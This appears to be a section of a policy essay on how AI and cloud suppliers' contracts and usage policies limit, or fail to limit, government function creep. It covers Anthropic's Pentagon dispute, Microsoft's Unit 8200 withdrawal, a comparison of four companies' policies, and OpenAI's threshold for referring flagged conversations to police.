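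The designation is narrower than Hegseth's announcement. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a summary by the law firm Wiley, reports that government lawyers told Lin's court contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. Those assurances concerned the section 3252 designation, which Lin later set aside. Anthropic had estimated that the full set of measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

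OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. According to the summary OpenAI published, the Pentagon could use its models for all lawful purposes, but OpenAI would run them in the cloud with its own safety checks and cleared staff. OpenAI said it would not support their use for mass domestic surveillance or for directing autonomous weapons. In a leaked internal memo, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called OpenAI's safety checks "safety theater".

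Amodei was a competitor who had just lost a customer, so the remark is weak evidence about OpenAI's checks. Anthropic had a firm contractual ban but no means of detecting a breach, while OpenAI accepted a looser contract in return for running the model itself, which would let it see some breaches. Outsiders cannot tell how well OpenAI's checks work, because the full contract and any record of blocked requests are secret.

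A contract that allows "any lawful use" is a weak barrier against function creep. Agencies usually change how they use a system long before a court rules on whether they may. Robodebt, for example, ran for more than four years before the government conceded that averaged income could not prove a debt. Border Patrol stops rest on genuine traffic offences, so a lawfulness test may not prevent them. Suppliers can ban uses themselves, but they are unelected, their limits could equally be foolish or self-serving, and an agency can escape the limits by changing supplier.

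### Microsoft and Unit 8200

The Microsoft case shows what withdrawing service can do when the supplier runs the computers. In August 2025 *The Guardian*, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli signals intelligence unit, had stored a vast archive of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, much of it in the Netherlands. Intelligence sources said that officers used the calls to help choose bombing targets in Gaza. One source said that when officers in the West Bank wanted to arrest someone but lacked a good enough reason, they searched the archive for an excuse. If that is accurate, the archive did more than supply leads, because officers also used it to justify arrests they already wanted to make.

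Microsoft had reviewed its work for the Israeli military earlier that year and said it had found no evidence that its technology had been used to harm people. After the press reports, it opened a second review. The investigators relied on Microsoft's own business records, which supported parts of the reporting, and did not read the customer's files. On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told staff that the company had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. He said that Microsoft does not provide technology for the mass surveillance of civilians.

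The withdrawal did not affect Microsoft's other contracts with the ministry, including cybersecurity work. The unit lost Microsoft's storage and processing services but kept its recordings. *The Guardian* reported that the unit had moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the first article, and that sources expected the data to go to Amazon's cloud.

Microsoft could act because the services ran on its own machines and its largest customers were elsewhere. Anthropic had neither advantage. Microsoft did not discover the problem through its own monitoring, however. Cloud companies promise not to read their customers' data, which is a sensible protection for hospitals and banks but also keeps the companies from seeing misuse. Without the leak, the unit would presumably have gone on using the service.

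### Usage policies and the four routes

Most agencies work under a company's published rules or a reseller's version of them, and never negotiate with a chief executive. The table covers versions in force in late 2025.

| Company | Policing and surveillance | Decisions about individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Restricts surveillance, tracking, profiling and biometric monitoring; allows back-office and some analytical work for police | Requires human review in areas such as law, finance and housing, but only where consumers see the output |
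| OpenAI | Bans real-time biometric identification in public for law enforcement, and predicting crime solely from profiling or personal traits | Bans automating high-stakes decisions without human review, including in policing, migration and essential government services |
| Google | Bans tracking or monitoring people without their consent | Bans automated decisions that seriously harm people's rights without human supervision, for example in social welfare |
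| Microsoft | Bans US police departments from using its Azure OpenAI service for face recognition | Requires human oversight of decisions that could affect a person's legal position, finances or human rights |

Governments can often get exceptions to usage policies, as with Anthropic's military terms. OpenAI's policy allows national security and intelligence work with the company's approval, and Google's policy lets the company make exceptions when the public benefit outweighs the harm. Readers of the public policies therefore cannot know which rules apply to a particular agency.

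Suppose a benefits office asks a language model to list claimants whose files contain conflicting statements, so that inspectors can investigate. All four policies would probably allow this. The office could then use the list as grounds for action by any of the four routes.

If the office dismissed the inspectors and issued penalties straight from the list, it would break OpenAI's, Google's and Microsoft's rules on human review. Anthropic's rule might not apply, since the claimants never use the model. If the office kept one clerk to approve each penalty with a click, it could claim to comply with all four companies' rules. The first version of Robodebt, in which staff handled the files but no longer checked with employers, would also satisfy these rules. So would a list like Lavender's, if an officer spent 20 seconds on each name.

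If the office sent the list to the immigration authorities, the supplier would see no difference, because the same office would still be typing the same requests. A ban on surveillance binds the account holder, and none of these clauses clearly stops a permitted user from passing a permitted result to someone with coercive powers.

Changing the threshold is even easier. An official could replace "clear contradictions" with "possible contradictions" in the instructions to the model, and the list might grow tenfold. The policies regulate purposes, and the purpose would still be to find inconsistent claims.

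Officials might cite the model's summary as proof that a claimant had lied. OpenAI's clause on predicting crime has the same loophole as the AI Act's ban because both use the word "solely". None of these clauses requires independent evidence, which Detroit's settlement requires before a photo lineup.

To limit function creep, a supplier's contract could bar an agency from penalising, arresting or detaining anyone on the basis of the model's output unless the agency also has evidence obtained without the model. The supplier could also ask for notice before the agency shares output with another body, and for regular figures on how many flags reviewers reject. If a clerk had approved 4,000 penalties and rejected none, the supplier would have good reason to question the reviews. These terms could work for a welfare office using the company's own service, but on a classified network the supplier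 would depend entirely on the customer's figures.

Suppliers have reasons not to demand such figures. They know little about benefits law or police evidence, customers may prefer a competitor that asks for less, and a company that demands the figures may share the blame if it ignores them. A government could remove the competitive disadvantage by putting the same clauses in all its contracts, but Hegseth's order to Pentagon buyers did the opposite.

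### From enforcing terms to informing the police

AI companies' own flagging systems can also acquire new uses. Software scans conversations for breaches of the usage policy, and employees review what it flags. The usual penalty is a warning or a closed account. When the company passes a flagged conversation to the police, the system's output reaches a new user with coercive powers, as Chicago's scores did.

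American law requires online services to report child sexual abuse material that they find, but reports about planned violence are mostly the company's choice. In August 2025 OpenAI said that a small team reviewed conversations in which users appeared to be planning to harm others, and that the company might refer cases to the police if they involved an imminent threat of serious physical harm. It did not refer self-harm cases, to protect users' privacy.

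In February 2026 an 18-year-old carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had flagged and closed the attacker's account in June 2025 over conversations about gun violence, and that employees had debated whether to tell the police. The company had decided that the case did not meet its threshold for doing so because it saw no credible or imminent plan.

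OpenAI then told the Canadian government that it had loosened its criteria for referrals and would now consider one even if the user had not discussed a target, a method and a time. It said it would have referred the account under the new rules. It also found that the attacker had opened a second account after the ban, so the ban had not enforced the company's own terms.

The case for a lower threshold is that the company may have the only warning, and police can combine it with what they already know. Canadian police had visited the attacker's home several times over mental health concerns and had once removed guns that they later returned. A referral that meant little by itself might have been important when combined with that history. Used this way, a referral is an investigative lead, and ignoring it could result in deaths.

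The first objection is the low base rate. Suppose 500 million people use a chatbot and 500 of them are planning serious violence. The detection rates below are invented.

| | Strict threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Planners referred | 20%, or 100 people | 60%, or 300 people |
| Others referred | 1 in a million, or 500 people | 1 in 50,000, or 10,000 people |
| Share of referrals that are right | 17% | 3% |

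The lower threshold leads to reports on 200 more dangerous people and 9,500 more harmless ones, or about 48 harmless people for each dangerous one. The harmless ones would include novelists, angry teenagers and people describing intrusive thoughts they will never act on. If the police phone them or check their records, many people would accept that many false reports. If the police send armed officers to the home of someone in a mental health crisis, some of those visits could end in injury or death. People who fear being reported may also stop confiding in anyone, including a chatbot that might have directed them to help.

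A single global threshold for referrals to police is hard to defend, because the consequences depend on the country. In Canada a report about extremism may lead to an interview. In Xinjiang officials detained people for far less than an angry conversation. A company that lowers its threshold for one police force therefore needs separate rules for others, and a way to refuse governments that ask for the same service.

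OpenAI at least announced its practice before the shooting and told a government when it changed the criteria, so the change was less hidden than Chicago's. But few users are likely to have noticed, and they had no say in it. One attacker's case also isn't enough to decide where the threshold should be, because the same rule would have applied to everyone who had similar conversations and then did nothing. The company could improve the decision by publishing how many referrals it makes in each country, and police could tell it how many led to an arrest, a visit or no action.
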